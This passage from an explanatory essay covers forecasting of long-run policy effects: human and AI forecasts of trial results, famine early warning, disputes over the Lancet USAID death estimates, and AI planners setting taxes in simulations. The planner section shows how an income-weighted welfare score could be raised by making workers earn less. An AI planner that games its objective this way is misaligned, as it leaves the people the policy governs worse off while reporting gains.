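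Statistical models of the economy seem to reach a limit at a similar time horizon. The economists Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West tested six models on 136 series of yearly data, covering ten economic variables in up to 18 countries. The Japanese blogger himaginary (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, quotes their conclusion that well-calibrated forecasts are possible up to 25 years ahead but not 50. A forecast is well calibrated if its ranges contain the outcome as often as it claims. Such ranges can still be too wide to help a finance minister, and none of these models predicts what difference a policy would make.

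### People forecasting what a programme will do

Bernard wanted to test forecasts of causal effects several years ahead without waiting years to score them. He found seven randomised trials already under way whose long-run results, from five to ten years after the start, were due in spring 2023. Only the early results were public, typically from two years after the start. A forecast of a ten-year result therefore extended about eight years past the public results, but Bernard could score it within months.

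The study's 511 participants were academics, members of the public, and experienced forecasters with strong records on public forecasting sites. They made 25,980 forecasts of short-run and long-run effects. Both academics and experienced forecasters were more accurate than the public. Bernard reported to Manifund that the experienced forecasters beat the academics when the score took account of the whole range of effects each person considered possible. The two groups were about equal when only the central estimate counted, so the experienced forecasters' advantage was a more realistic sense of how far off they might be. All three groups were overconfident.

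Neither academics nor experienced forecasters consistently beat simple benchmarks. The study also gave randomly chosen participants advice on forecasting, more detail about the programme, or background on the place where it ran, and found no evidence that any of these improved accuracy. If such information does not help, longer briefings for government advisers are unlikely to make their forecasts much more accurate.

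Bernard was himself overconfident about recruiting for the study. Beforehand, he was 75% sure that, with funding, he could recruit 30 top forecasters at $50 an hour. He spent $1,100 of his $3,000, enough for about 11 people at the planned rate, and told Manifund that he had underestimated how busy top forecasters were.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares estimates of the risk of biological catastrophe from subject specialists with those from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The paper favours the superforecasters' lower estimates, partly because of Bernard's results, but concedes that predicting a development programme's effect over two to nine years is very different from predicting catastrophes over a century.

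Researchers post descriptions of unfinished studies on the Social Science Prediction Platform, and other people predict the results. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024, which received more than 53,000 forecasts. Results were available for 66 projects and about 34,000 of the forecasts.

Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted the actual effect quite well, so they could often tell a strong programme from a weak one. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the particular field did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate. This suggests that a minister who gives more weight to the most confident advisers would tend to rely on less accurate ones.

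DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that some people forecast well across many studies. The two researchers used this to design better forecasts, shrinking the predicted effects and giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters. The shrinkage works like the correction for the optimiser's curse. Analysts can base it on a record of similar past forecasts, but governments rarely keep one for national reforms.

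Experts can also remain optimistic despite contrary evidence. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* reports predictions by doctoral students, academics and policy practitioners of how many people would comply with a programme and what it would achieve. The researchers told a random subset of the forecasters that a pilot had found no effect. The forecasters were too optimistic and barely reacted to this news, and self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to it.

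Practice reduces this bias but does not remove it. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that even the most experienced behavioural scientists overestimated the effect of nudges, which are small changes in how people encounter a choice. Their bias was larger than the difference in bias between them and novices.

### AI models forecasting trial results

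In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested whether large language models can make causal forecasts. The models were already strong at state forecasts, which predict what will happen. According to the title of a July 2026 Forecasting Research Institute post that Vivalt cites, AI models have probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test made up of questions about future events. This suggests that the best models predict events better than most people do.

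She also cites a paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. Their method has a model simulate participants' answers and calculates the effect from them. They tested it mainly on survey experiments in psychology and political science. Participants in such experiments answer minutes after the treatment, so the results provide little evidence about effects that build up over years.

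Vivalt asked the models for the size of the effect directly. Economists often register a plan describing a study's treatment, participants and outcomes before they know the results. She collected plans for 39 studies whose results first appeared in 2026. One AI model wrote forecasting questions from the plans without seeing the results, and another reviewed the questions. A typical question was by how many percentage points a set of pricing schemes would change a visitor's chance of buying something from a shop. The models then answered without access to the web or other tools.

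The models wrote 14,103 questions, but most matched no single number in the finished papers. After checks on the match and on whether the effect could be expressed in standard deviations of the outcome, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

To keep the test fair, Vivalt scored each model only on results that appeared after its training data ended. For the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Half its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, or 0.8 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. The table compares the models on these 862 questions by mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, with each paper weighted equally.

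| Forecaster | Cut-off reported by the developer | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.0213 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0299 |
| Average effect in the other papers | | 0.0348 |
| Zero for every question | | 0.0400 |

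GPT-6 Astra's forecasts had 39% less squared error than always guessing the average effect from the other papers, and 47% less than always guessing zero. Both rules are crude, although the average uses results that nobody had when the forecasts were made.

The forecasts look better when judged by median error than by squared error. The square root of the model's squared error of 0.0213 is about 0.15 standard deviations, almost three times the median error, because the forecasts for a few papers were far off. Always forecasting zero gives a corresponding figure of 0.2, which measures how large the effects were. By this measure, the model's typical miss was almost three quarters the size of the typical effect.

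Part of that error comes from chance variation in the reported effects. Vivalt subtracted this noise for the 538 questions that had the necessary data. The model's squared error fell to 0.0145, compared with 0.0323 for predicting the average of other papers and 0.0383 for predicting zero effect.

A decision-maker would more naturally compare the model with past studies of the same programme. Vivalt used an older collection of evaluations in poor countries and predicted each study from the others on the same kind of programme and outcome. The squared error was 0.095, but effects in that collection were larger than in the newer papers. After she rescaled them to match, the error fell to 0.035. GPT-6 Astra's error was still lower, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the two methods were equally accurate.

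The models were better than Bernard's participants at judging their own uncertainty. Vivalt asked them for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, as its ranges contained the result only 65% of the time. Knowing which forecasts are weak helps a government see where a trial would be most worth paying for.

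The largest forecasts were somewhat too large. When GPT-6 Astra's forecast was 0.10 higher, the reported effect was on average only 0.086 higher. A ministry that had the model score hundreds of programmes and chose the one with the highest forecast should therefore expect a smaller effect than the model predicted, though the shortfall would be much smaller than with the faulty simulator.

Vivalt compared the models with formulas, not with people answering the same questions. The models beat simple benchmarks, which Bernard's participants did not do consistently. This suggests that AI has an advantage, but the two studies used different trials, benchmarks and horizons, so they don't show how large it is.

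The selection of studies may also overstate the models' accuracy. Vivalt could use only results that matched a question in a detailed plan, and she notes that well-documented studies may be the easiest to predict. Models tended to do better when the plan was longer. Two studies, one of newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and one of admissions to US nursing homes, supplied 594 of the 862 questions, so the number of papers is a better measure of the amount of evidence than the number of questions.

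### Did the models already know the answers?

If a model's training text contained the results of a trial, the model could repeat them and appear to have predicted them. Researchers call this leakage. It rules out the most obvious test of long-range forecasting skill, asking a present-day model Tetlock's questions from 1997. The model's training text includes the fact that Pakistan tested a nuclear bomb in 1998, and telling the model to imagine that it is still 1997 does not remove that information.

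Even partial leakage can distort a score. Suppose a model with no skill had memorised the results of a fifth of the papers and predicted zero for the rest. If the memorised papers had effects of ordinary size, its squared error would fall from 0.040 to 0.032, which looks like modest skill. It would have to memorise almost half the papers to match GPT-6 Astra's score.

A model may have seen a study's results even if the paper appeared after the model's training cut-off date, because results often circulate before publication. Vivalt found earlier disclosures in seminar abstracts, presentation slides, a programme report and news coverage, and she excluded any paper with even one result that might have been public. She also asked the models to say when they recalled a result. They reported recalling none from the 39 studies she kept but some from studies she had excluded, so they could at least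 sometimes recognise results they had seen.

Two further checks make leakage an unlikely explanation for the accuracy. Vivalt removed the papers that each model had predicted best, up to ten of the 21, and every model still beat the average of the other papers. Older models also did almost as well as newer ones. Claude Opus 4.6's training data ended in August 2025, nine months before the first result in the table came out, and its error was only slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-5.1 did worse, but it is a less capable model.

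Some plans included pilot results, which could be clues to the outcomes. The nursing-home plan, for example, gave racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points from an earlier test. Excluding the three papers with such plans raised GPT-6 Astra's error slightly, to 0.023, and the errors of the two simple rules to 0.038 and 0.044. Vivalt cannot fully rule out that some researchers revised their plans after seeing results.

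### Ten-year skill remains untested

Vivalt reports accuracy by model, by release date and by paper, but not by how long after the treatment researchers measured the outcome. Many of the studies were surveys or short experiments, such as a three-month trial of AI assistance in drafting patents, though one was a two-year school experiment with an AI tutor. The average error across such studies could be low even if the models were poor at predicting effects several years later.

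A trial's follow-up period is different from the time between a model's cut-off and the trial's result. A trial that began in 2016 might publish its ten-year results next month, and today's models could try to predict them. Bernard's study shows that this design works. The design would test whether models can predict effects that develop slowly, such as whether the gain from a cash grant lasts or fades. But the models' training data would already cover the pandemic, the inflation that followed and other major events of those ten years. An official who chooses a policy in 2026 for its results in 2036 has no such information about the coming decade.

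Accuracy measured in standard deviations is also a poor guide to how well a model forecasts deaths. The hypothetical country's policy lowers a person's chance of dying within ten years from 8% to 7.92%. The standard deviation of dying or surviving is √(0.08 × 0.92), or about 0.27, so the effect is 0.003 standard deviations. GPT-6 Astra's median error was about 18 times as large, which would correspond to about 144,000 deaths. Its errors would probably be much smaller for an outcome on which few programmes have large effects, but a forecaster could then do almost as well by always predicting no effect. The score would barely differ between a model that can tell whether a policy saves 8,000 people or kills 8,000 and a model that cannot.

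For a real test, researchers would have to collect a model's forecasts now about trials that are just starting, then score them in 2036. Collecting the forecasts would cost very little. But by 2036 the models would be long out of date, and officials would be taking advice from newer ones without a ten-year record.

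## How famine and mortality are forecast and counted

Officials have published forecasts of hunger for decades, and later assessments show how many of them came true. The best-known come from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government created in 1985 after a famine in Ethiopia. These forecasts look months ahead, not ten years. Forecasters and aid agencies both describe hunger using a five-phase scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC).

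### When hunger counts as a famine

An area is in Famine, the fifth IPC phase, when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day (Better World Campaign, *IPC Famine Factsheet*, 2025). UN News (2024) gives a separate death threshold for children of four in every 10,000 a day.

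Two deaths per 10,000 people a day amount to 73 per 1,000 a year, about nine times the death rate of the hypothetical country in the first section. In an area of 500,000 people, that rate means 100 deaths a day. USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022) gives the numbers for the milder phases.

| Phase | Children with acute malnutrition | Deaths per 10,000 people a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Stressed) | 5–10% | |
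| 3 (Crisis) | 10–15% | |
| 4 (Emergency) | 15–30% | 1 to 2 |
| 5 (Famine) | 30% or more | 2 or more |

Many people can starve in an area that is not classified as in Famine. If 15% of households in a city of two million have run out of food, 300,000 people are in what the IPC calls Catastrophe, but the city is below the 20% threshold for Famine. An area of 500,000 people where 95 die each day is classified as in Emergency, the phase below Famine.

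The deaths also have to happen before anyone can measure them. FEWS NET (2024) explains that analysts can use the label "Famine Likely" when they lack the data for a full classification but the other evidence points to famine. A Famine Review Committee of independent experts examines the evidence before a famine declaration.

### How often the warnings are right

FEWS NET covered more than 30 countries and projected food crises eight months ahead (Kent, 2025, *A US-run system alerts the world to famines*). Its analysts combine data on drought, crops, food prices and conflict. Eight months is enough time to ship food. *U.S. famine warning system comes back, but questions loom* (Emanuel, 2025) reports that FEWS NET's warnings of a drought in Ethiopia in 2016 helped to put food aid in the right places, and that nobody starved.

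*Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) compared projections for 25 African countries between 2009 and 2020 with the assessments that followed. The projections matched the assessments 84% of the time, but were much less accurate in severe food crises. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) used smaller areas, defined by how people make a living, and found 78% accuracy, which varied widely by region and period.

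Such percentages can overstate a forecaster's skill because severe crises are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 districts will be in Emergency or worse next season. A forecaster who names 40 districts and is right about 20 of them makes 20 false alarms and misses 30 crises, for an accuracy of 95%. Someone who never warned of anything would also score 95%. Relief agencies learn more from the share of crises the forecaster caught (40% here) and the share of warnings that came true (50%).

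Both studies also measured accuracy against FEWS NET's own later assessments. If its analysts misjudged a remote district in the same way twice, the projection would count as correct. Warnings that helped prevent a crisis count as mistakes.

Machine-learning models can use sources that analysts have no time to read. Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2023), in *Predicting food crises using news streams*, extracted warning signs from 11.2 million news articles. Across 21 countries between 2009 and 2020, models that included these signs predicted district-level food crises up to 12 months ahead better than models without news text.

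Lentz, Michelson and colleagues (2019), in *A data-driven approach improves food insecurity crisis prediction*, trained a model on data from Malawi for 2010–11 and tested it on 2013. It correctly classified between 83% and 99% of the hungriest groups of villages, depending on the measure of hunger, compared with at most 10% for the prevailing method. The model used current prices and rainfall, so it mostly detected existing hunger. These rates also don't measure how many false alarms it raised elsewhere.

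These forecasts all predict conditions, so they do not show how much of the hunger a land reform or an export ban caused. A ten-year famine forecast would also have to predict future wars and policies.

### The interruption of FEWS NET

FEWS NET went offline on 30 January 2025, when the Trump administration froze foreign aid, as Chase-Lubitz (2025) reported in *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze*. It was the first shutdown in the system's 40 years. The contractors dismissed their staff, and the archive of past data disappeared from the web. Machine-learning forecasters depend on such archives to train and check their models.

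Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online* describes a gradual return later in 2025, with the State Department taking over management. The system's only report in the meantime came out in May. Emanuel found that some dismissed staff had kept working informally.

FEWS NET has only partly resumed its reporting. It has not reported on Gaza since the autumn of 2025, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). Its August 2026 brief on food needs left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, although about a third of Somalis, 6.5 million people, faced acute food insecurity. The State Department said that coverage has always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost. On 31 August it told NPR that reporting on all three countries would resume in September.

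Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior aid official who now runs the charity Refugees International, offered another explanation, that continued reporting would document the damage done by the administration's own aid cuts. This is a critic's guess about the motive, but the government has a conflict of interest regardless, because it cut the aid and also controls one of the main tools for measuring the effect.

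The UN-led IPC process has a similar weakness because it works with national governments. WYSU (2025) reports that Sudan's government stopped cooperating with the IPC in 2024, whereas FEWS NET did not need a local government's help to produce its reports.

### Food supply and access to food

Early warning systems track prices and incomes as well as harvests, partly because of the economist Amartya Sen. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he argued that people starve when they lose the means of obtaining food, which can happen even when a country has plenty. These means, which he called entitlements, include growing food, buying it with wages, trading for it and receiving it from the state.

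For a farm labourer who buys rice, the calculation is

rice per month = (daily wage × days of work) ÷ price of rice

Suppose a labourer earns 100 a day for 25 days and rice costs 50 a kilogram, so the wages buy 50 kilograms. Floods then cut the work to 15 days, and traders who expect a bad harvest double the price. The wages now buy 15 kilograms, 70% less, before the harvest has changed.

Sen's main case was the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. By his figures, the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice much faster than rural wages. In Bangladesh, famine struck in 1974, when food per head was higher than in any other year between 1971 and 1975.

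A model that predicted famine from harvests alone would have given no warning in either case. It would need data on wages, employment, food prices and the price of livestock in grain for each group with a different livelihood. An AI planner that used total harvest as a proxy for hunger could miss a famine or, worse, might favour a mechanisation programme that raised output by 5% but left a million labourers without wages to buy any of it.

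Peter Bowbrick, in *The causes of famine* (1986), argued that Sen had relied on bad statistics and that Bengal really was short of food. The difference matters for relief, because if there is too little rice, giving the poor money to buy it only raises the price. Officials had estimated Bengal's harvests crudely, and an error of 10% would be twice the shortfall Sen found. Sen's framework allows for famines that begin with a failed harvest, because farmers who lose their crop also lose their entitlement to food. Bowbrick's objection is therefore stronger against Sen's account of Bengal than against his general theory.

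Alex de Waal, who studied the Darfur famine of 1984–85, found that people chose to go hungry to keep their animals and seed for the next year, and that many died of diseases that spread where displaced families crowded around dirty water. A model of who could afford food would leave out both. Sen's entitlements cover only legal ways of getting food, as he acknowledged, so the concept fits poorly where soldiers loot grain or block roads.

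### The claim that USAID prevented 92 million deaths

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) distributed much of the country's foreign aid until the government dismantled it in 2025. That year, researchers from the Barcelona Institute for Global Health, the Federal University of Bahia and elsewhere published a study in *The Lancet*. They estimated that the agency's funding had prevented 91.8 million deaths between 2001 and 2021, and that ending it would cause 14.1 million additional deaths by 2030. Politicians and newspapers have repeated both figures, which cover periods long enough to matter for judging policy.

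The researchers compared 133 countries over 21 years. They sorted each country's yearly funding per head into four bands and used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, which in simplified form is

log(death rate) = country effect + funding-band effect + other factors + crisis years

The country effect absorbs anything fixed about a place, such as its geography. The other factors included income, literacy, sanitation and the number of doctors. The model therefore estimates whether death rates in a country were lower when its funding was in a higher band. The result is a rate ratio, the death rate in a band divided by the rate in the lowest band. The last column of the table applies these ratios to a country with 80,000 deaths a year.

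| USAID funding per head per year | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Deaths apparently prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1.96 | 1 | 0 |
| $1.97 to $3.96 | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.99) | 5,100 (800 to 9,900) |
| $3.97 to $7.09 | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) | 7,900 (2,500 to 14,100) |
| $7.10 or more | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.93) | 14,100 (6,000 to 22,600) |

Adding up such figures for every country and year gives the 91.8 million. Taken literally, the bands have odd consequences. In a country of 10 million people, one more cent per head, or $100,000 in total, would prevent 5,100 deaths if it moved the country from the lowest band to the next. The researchers defended the bands by saying that nobody knew the shape of the relationship, and they reported similar results without them.

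The interval for the total is 85.7 to 98.3 million, or about 7% either way. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where the interval for the highest band is 6,000 to 22,600 deaths. An error in one of the three ratios affects every country in that band in the same direction, so adding more countries doesn't cancel it. According to a comment on a CFA Institute page, more than a billion people died worldwide in the period, so the interval implies that the effect of one agency is known to within about half a percent of that number.

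### Objections to the estimate

Aaron Brown's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (Reason, 2026) compares the study's estimate of deaths prevented by USAID with the worldwide fall in death rates. If the 2001 death rate had persisted, about 79 million more people would have died by 2021, which is fewer than the study's estimate for USAID alone. After a critic pointed out that the population had aged, Brown recalculated with constant death rates at each age and got 160 million. The study's estimate for USAID is more than half of that.

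These comparisons make the estimate look implausible, but they cannot refute it. Aid can prevent a rise in death rates as well as lower them, and the study attributes 25.5 million of its total to HIV/AIDS, an epidemic that was still growing in 2001. The contributions of American aid, other donors and local governments can also add up to more than 100%, like those of the drought and the grain levy in the first section.

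Brown's other objection is that funding rose while mortality fell, so the same method would attribute the fall to anything that rose over the period, such as the stock market. Whether he is right depends on whether the model includes a separate effect for every year, which would remove any trend that all countries share. The study's methods section lists markers only for four periods of crisis, but its discussion mentions effects for country and year. With the crisis markers alone, a worldwide improvement in medicine could look like an effect of aid.

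As a check, the researchers applied the model to deaths from injuries, which aid should barely affect, and found no significant association. This is some evidence that the method does not attribute just any decline in deaths to aid.

*I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, partly reproduces the study with 129 countries and without its control variables. Using the study's funding bands, the post found death rates about 13.5% lower in the highest-funded group, close to the published 15%. When the writer redrew the bands each year, so that general growth in aid could not move a country up a band, the difference shrank to about 6% and was no longer statistically significant. A different count model gave about 5%, also not significant.

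The writer concluded that the researchers had probably chosen their methods to get strong results. A commenter replied that a simpler analysis without the controls has less power, so some versions should be expected to lose significance. The commenter is right that this loss is weak evidence of manipulation, but the estimate still depends heavily on choices that readers cannot check without the researchers' code.

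The study's main list of control variables doesn't include aid from other donors. Countries that received a lot from USAID probably received a lot from others too, in which case the estimate for USAID includes some of the effect of other donors' aid. A 2026 follow-up by the same group is consistent with this. According to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*, it examined all official aid to 93 countries and found an association with 23% lower mortality. Reason points out that USAID provided about a sixth of that aid at its peak, but would account for two thirds of the effect if both estimates were right.

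Evidence beyond this model also indicates that aid saves lives. *The impact of official development assistance for health on health outcomes*, a systematic review, describes a study of PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV/AIDS. Between 2003 and 2008, adult deaths fell from 8.3 to 4.1 per 1,000 in the programme's focus countries and from 8.5 to 6.9 in others. The extra fall of 2.6 per 1,000 would mean 13,000 fewer deaths a year in a country with five million adults. The study has a comparison group, and the drugs are known to keep people with HIV alive.

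### From past aid to future deaths

The researchers projected each country's characteristics forward from 2021 to 2030 and ran the regression twice, once with funding kept at its 2023 level and once with funding cut by 83% in 2025 and ended from 2026. Deaths were higher in the second run by 1.8 million in 2025 and by about 2.4 to 2.5 million in each later year, for a total of 14.1 million, with an interval of 8.5 to 19.7 million.

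This step assumes that withdrawing aid raises deaths by as much as giving it lowered them. That may be roughly true of HIV drugs, which patients need for life. It is less likely to be true of a well or a trained nurse, since both remain when the money stops. The projection also holds everything else fixed. *The absurd Lancet estimates* (2026), a blog post, lists among the projection's main faults the assumption that other funders and governments would not respond.

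Some governments have responded to the fall in American health aid with their own money. Nigeria's lawmakers added $200 million to the health budget, against a loss of perhaps $500 million in aid, according to a think tank's analysis (Center for Global Development, 2025). South Africa promised money to continue HIV treatment. But many other donors were cutting their aid at the same time, which would increase the number of deaths.

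The interval reflects uncertainty about the regression's coefficients but not about what the US government would do. In Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end*, Davide Rasella, one of the researchers, said the cut now looked smaller than 40%, not the announced 83%. In The College Fix's *NYU professor challenges patently absurd claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million*, Brooke Nichols, an infectious disease modeller at Boston University, defended the estimate of past deaths but said the projections "carry greater uncertainty".

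The 2026 follow-up projected 9.4 million deaths by 2030 if recent declines in aid from all donors continue, and 22.6 million if the cuts become severe. Reason magazine calls this a retreat, since the lower figure covers cuts by many donors but is below the earlier projection for the end of USAID. However, part of the difference comes from a milder assumption about cuts by the United States.

### What the data since 2025 show

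In an early comparison with recorded deaths, Brown calculated that the study implied about 58,000 deaths in Egypt in May 2025. The UN's figure was 46,365, fewer than in May 2024. He grants that one month proves little and that money already awarded may still have been flowing. His calculation also overstates the deaths the study implies. The study's rate ratios imply that ending all aid raises deaths by at most 18%, and by that much only in countries that received at least $7.10 per head. Egypt has over 100 million people, so it would have needed more than $700 million a year to reach that level.

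Other researchers have worked from spending instead of national death rates. The Center for Global Development calculates

lives lost = lives saved per dollar × dollars cut

It assumes that saving a life costs $3,457 through health aid and $17,837 through humanitarian and food aid. The result for 2025 depends on the comparison year and on whether spending is measured as money paid out or as new commitments.

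| Measure of the cut in 2025 | Lives lost compared with 2023 | Lives lost compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid out | 510,000 | 1,010,000 |
| New commitments | 670,000 | 1,600,000 |

Changing the baseline year alone doubles the estimate. All four figures are below the 1.8 million that the *Lancet* study projected for 2025. They do not account for any response by others, and they use the average cost of saving a life, although officials gave some priority to life-saving programmes when they made the cuts. In July 2026, a running tracker by Nichols put the projected one-year toll at 781,343, according to Reason.

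These numbers are calculated from budgets, not counted from recorded deaths, and they roughly agree partly because they use similar assumptions about what a dollar buys. The Center for Global Development cites reports of more deaths from malnutrition in northern Nigeria and Somalia and from malaria in northern Cameroon, but describes any total as guesswork because data on what happened to the programmes are missing. The current evidence supports little more than the view Lee Crawfurd, a researcher there, gave CNN for *One year on from dismantling of USAID*, that people should treat the precise numbers with caution but that large numbers of deaths were likely.

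### Counting deaths where few people register them

Many of the countries that lost aid have no registry that records most deaths. The *Lancet* study took its mortality data from the Global Burden of Disease project, which fills such gaps with statistical models. Analysts who use these data to estimate the effect of aid are therefore partly studying the assumptions of those models.

In a crisis, researchers usually visit a sample of households and ask who lived there at the start of a recall period and who has died since. Then

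death rate = deaths ÷ (people × days) × 10,000

If 3,000 people reported 54 deaths over 90 days, the rate would be 2.0 per 10,000 a day, which is the famine threshold. Chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 2.5, and the interval would be wider if deaths clustered in certain villages. Analysts therefore could not use a survey of this size to distinguish an Emergency from a Famine.

A mortality survey measures all deaths, so analysts estimate excess deaths by subtracting a normal death rate, which they often have to guess. If a region of two million people has a measured rate of 1.2 deaths per 10,000 people a day over a year, a normal rate of 0.3 gives 65,700 excess deaths, and a normal rate of 0.6 gives 43,800. A survey error of 0.3 in either direction widens the range to between 21,900 and 87,600.

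Some errors in mortality surveys do not shrink with a larger sample. If everyone in a household has died, no one is left to report the deaths, and interviewers cannot reach the areas with the worst fighting. Families who fled may be missing from the survey, or the deaths they report may be counted in another region's figures.

Researchers can also estimate total deaths by comparing incomplete lists. If a burial record has 400 names, a hospital record has 300 and 60 people appear on both, the hospital record includes 15% of the buried, which suggests that it includes 15% of all deaths. The estimated total is then 300 ÷ 0.15 = 2,000. This works only if appearing on one list does not make a person more likely to appear on the other. People who lived near a town are more likely to be on both, and in that case the true total is higher than the estimate.

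Years after a famine, demographers can estimate its toll by comparing two censuses. Suppose growth at the old rate would have given a country 10 million people, but the second census counts 9.7 million. The 300,000 missing include people who died, people who left and babies who were never born because of hunger. If the second census also overlooked 1% of the population, about 100,000 of the missing were alive and still in the country.

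Researchers must also decide which deaths to attribute to the famine. If a malnourished child dies of measles in a camp, one analyst may count it as a famine death and another as a death from disease or war. Estimates of the death toll from China's 1959 to 1961 famine still differ by more than ten million, despite decades of work with several censuses.

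## AI systems setting policy in simulated economies and epidemics

In a simulator, researchers can record every outcome and rerun the same decade under a different policy, which they can't do in a real country. An AI planner is an AI system that searches for better policies by repeated trials in a simulator. It sets a rule, such as a schedule of tax rates, simulated people respond, and the program scores the resulting welfare. The planner then changes the rule and tries again. Some recent simulators use a large language model to play the people, the government or both.

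### What the planner maximises

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, built a planner that sets income tax rates for simulated workers. At each step the simulator collects the tax, shares the revenue equally among the workers and calculates

welfare = sum over all workers of (utility ÷ income before tax)

Utility measures how well off a worker is. In the simpler version it is

utility = (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) − ψ × h^δ

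Here c is income after tax, including the worker's share of the revenue, and h is hours worked. The number η sets how quickly extra money loses its value, and ψ and δ set how unpleasant long hours are. Dividing by income gives poorer workers more weight, so utility counts five times as much for a worker who earns $20,000 as for one who earns $100,000.

Dividing utility by income also lets a planner raise the score by making people earn less. Suppose a worker earns $100,000 and has a utility of 10. A tax rise leads the worker to halve their hours, so their earnings fall to $50,000 and their utility falls to 6. The worker is worse off, but their contribution to the score, with income in thousands, rises from 10 ÷ 100 = 0.10 to 6 ÷ 50 = 0.12.

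### Planners that set taxes

Stephan Zheng and co-authors, then at the software company Salesforce, introduced the AI Economist in 2020 and published a fuller version in 2022. In its simulated economy, an AI planner set tax rates for workers who gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. Both the planner and the workers improved through reinforcement learning. On a score that multiplied equality by productivity, the planner's tax rates did 16% better than the best alternative, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Some workers learned to reduce their tax by alternating between high and low incomes, without being programmed to.

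In 2021 the same group fitted a simulator to US data on COVID-19. The planner played the federal government and set only the subsidies, while separate learning agents played the states and chose how strictly to restrict activity. Together, their policies scored higher on a measure combining health and the economy than the policies governments had followed. The researchers cautioned that the simulation greatly simplified the pandemic and that its output should not guide real decisions.

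Saez's formula gives the best tax rate on an extra dollar of income as

rate = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people above that income, a describes how quickly high incomes become rare, and e measures how strongly income responds to tax. With G at 0.2 and a at 2, the best rate is 62% if e is 0.25 and 44% if e is 0.5. Karten and colleagues argue that e changes whenever the rates change, so a planner that keeps watching how workers respond could adapt better than a formula with a fixed e.

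The planner and its 100 workers all run on a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker has an earning power drawn to match US census data and a written profile, such as that of a 32-year-old start-up founder who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. The model proposes each new choice from a prompt that lists which past choices scored well, without any retraining.

The planner has to let workers adapt before it evaluates a rule. It reached 62% of the estimated maximum welfare when it changed the rates every 8 steps and 90% when it waited 128 steps. The simulated workers adapt that quickly because they can change only their hours. Real workers also retrain, move abroad and retire early, which can take years.

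With the seven US federal tax brackets, the planner's rates scored 93% higher than the real US rates. The researchers used a systematic search as a stand-in for Saez's method, and the rates it found scored 114% higher than the US rates. According to the paper's abstract, the planner improves on Saez's solutions, but Saez-type rates scored higher than the planner's in both of the paper's comparisons. The researchers found those Saez-type rates by adjusting the planner's, so the comparisons don't show how well Saez's method would do without the planner's rates to start from.

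The 93% gain also depends on how the simulation models workers' satisfaction with taxes. In the seven-bracket version, the language model labels each worker as satisfied or dissatisfied, and the researchers set the penalty so that a rate one bracket away from what a worker wants halves that worker's utility. If hours and incomes stayed the same, moving every worker from dissatisfied to satisfied would double the score. Much of the gain could therefore come from these labels rather than from changes in hours or incomes.

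Karten and colleagues also let the workers vote each year to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger. They claim that the rules then evolve with the economy, which stabilises long-run outcomes and mitigates the Lucas critique, the argument that people change their behaviour when the rules change. They did not test this claim directly. In a society of three workers, two repeatedly elected each other as planner, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, leadership changed almost every year, and welfare rose or drifted with the quality of the latest planner.

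Voting changes who sets the rates, but it provides no evidence that the simulated workers respond to new rates as real workers would, which is the question Lucas raised. Changing planners almost every year also resembles the series of unannounced decisions whose effects Lucas thought economists could not predict.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, found that a planner based on a language model beat Saez's formula. They simulated 50 households over 120 months and scored each tax system by

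equality × average wealth

where equality is 1 minus a standard measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient. For the first 40 months the planner did no better than Saez's formula or the US federal rates. It then pulled ahead and stayed there, so a government that judged it after three years would have seen no benefit. Inflation settled at about 8% under the planner and was lowest under Saez's formula.

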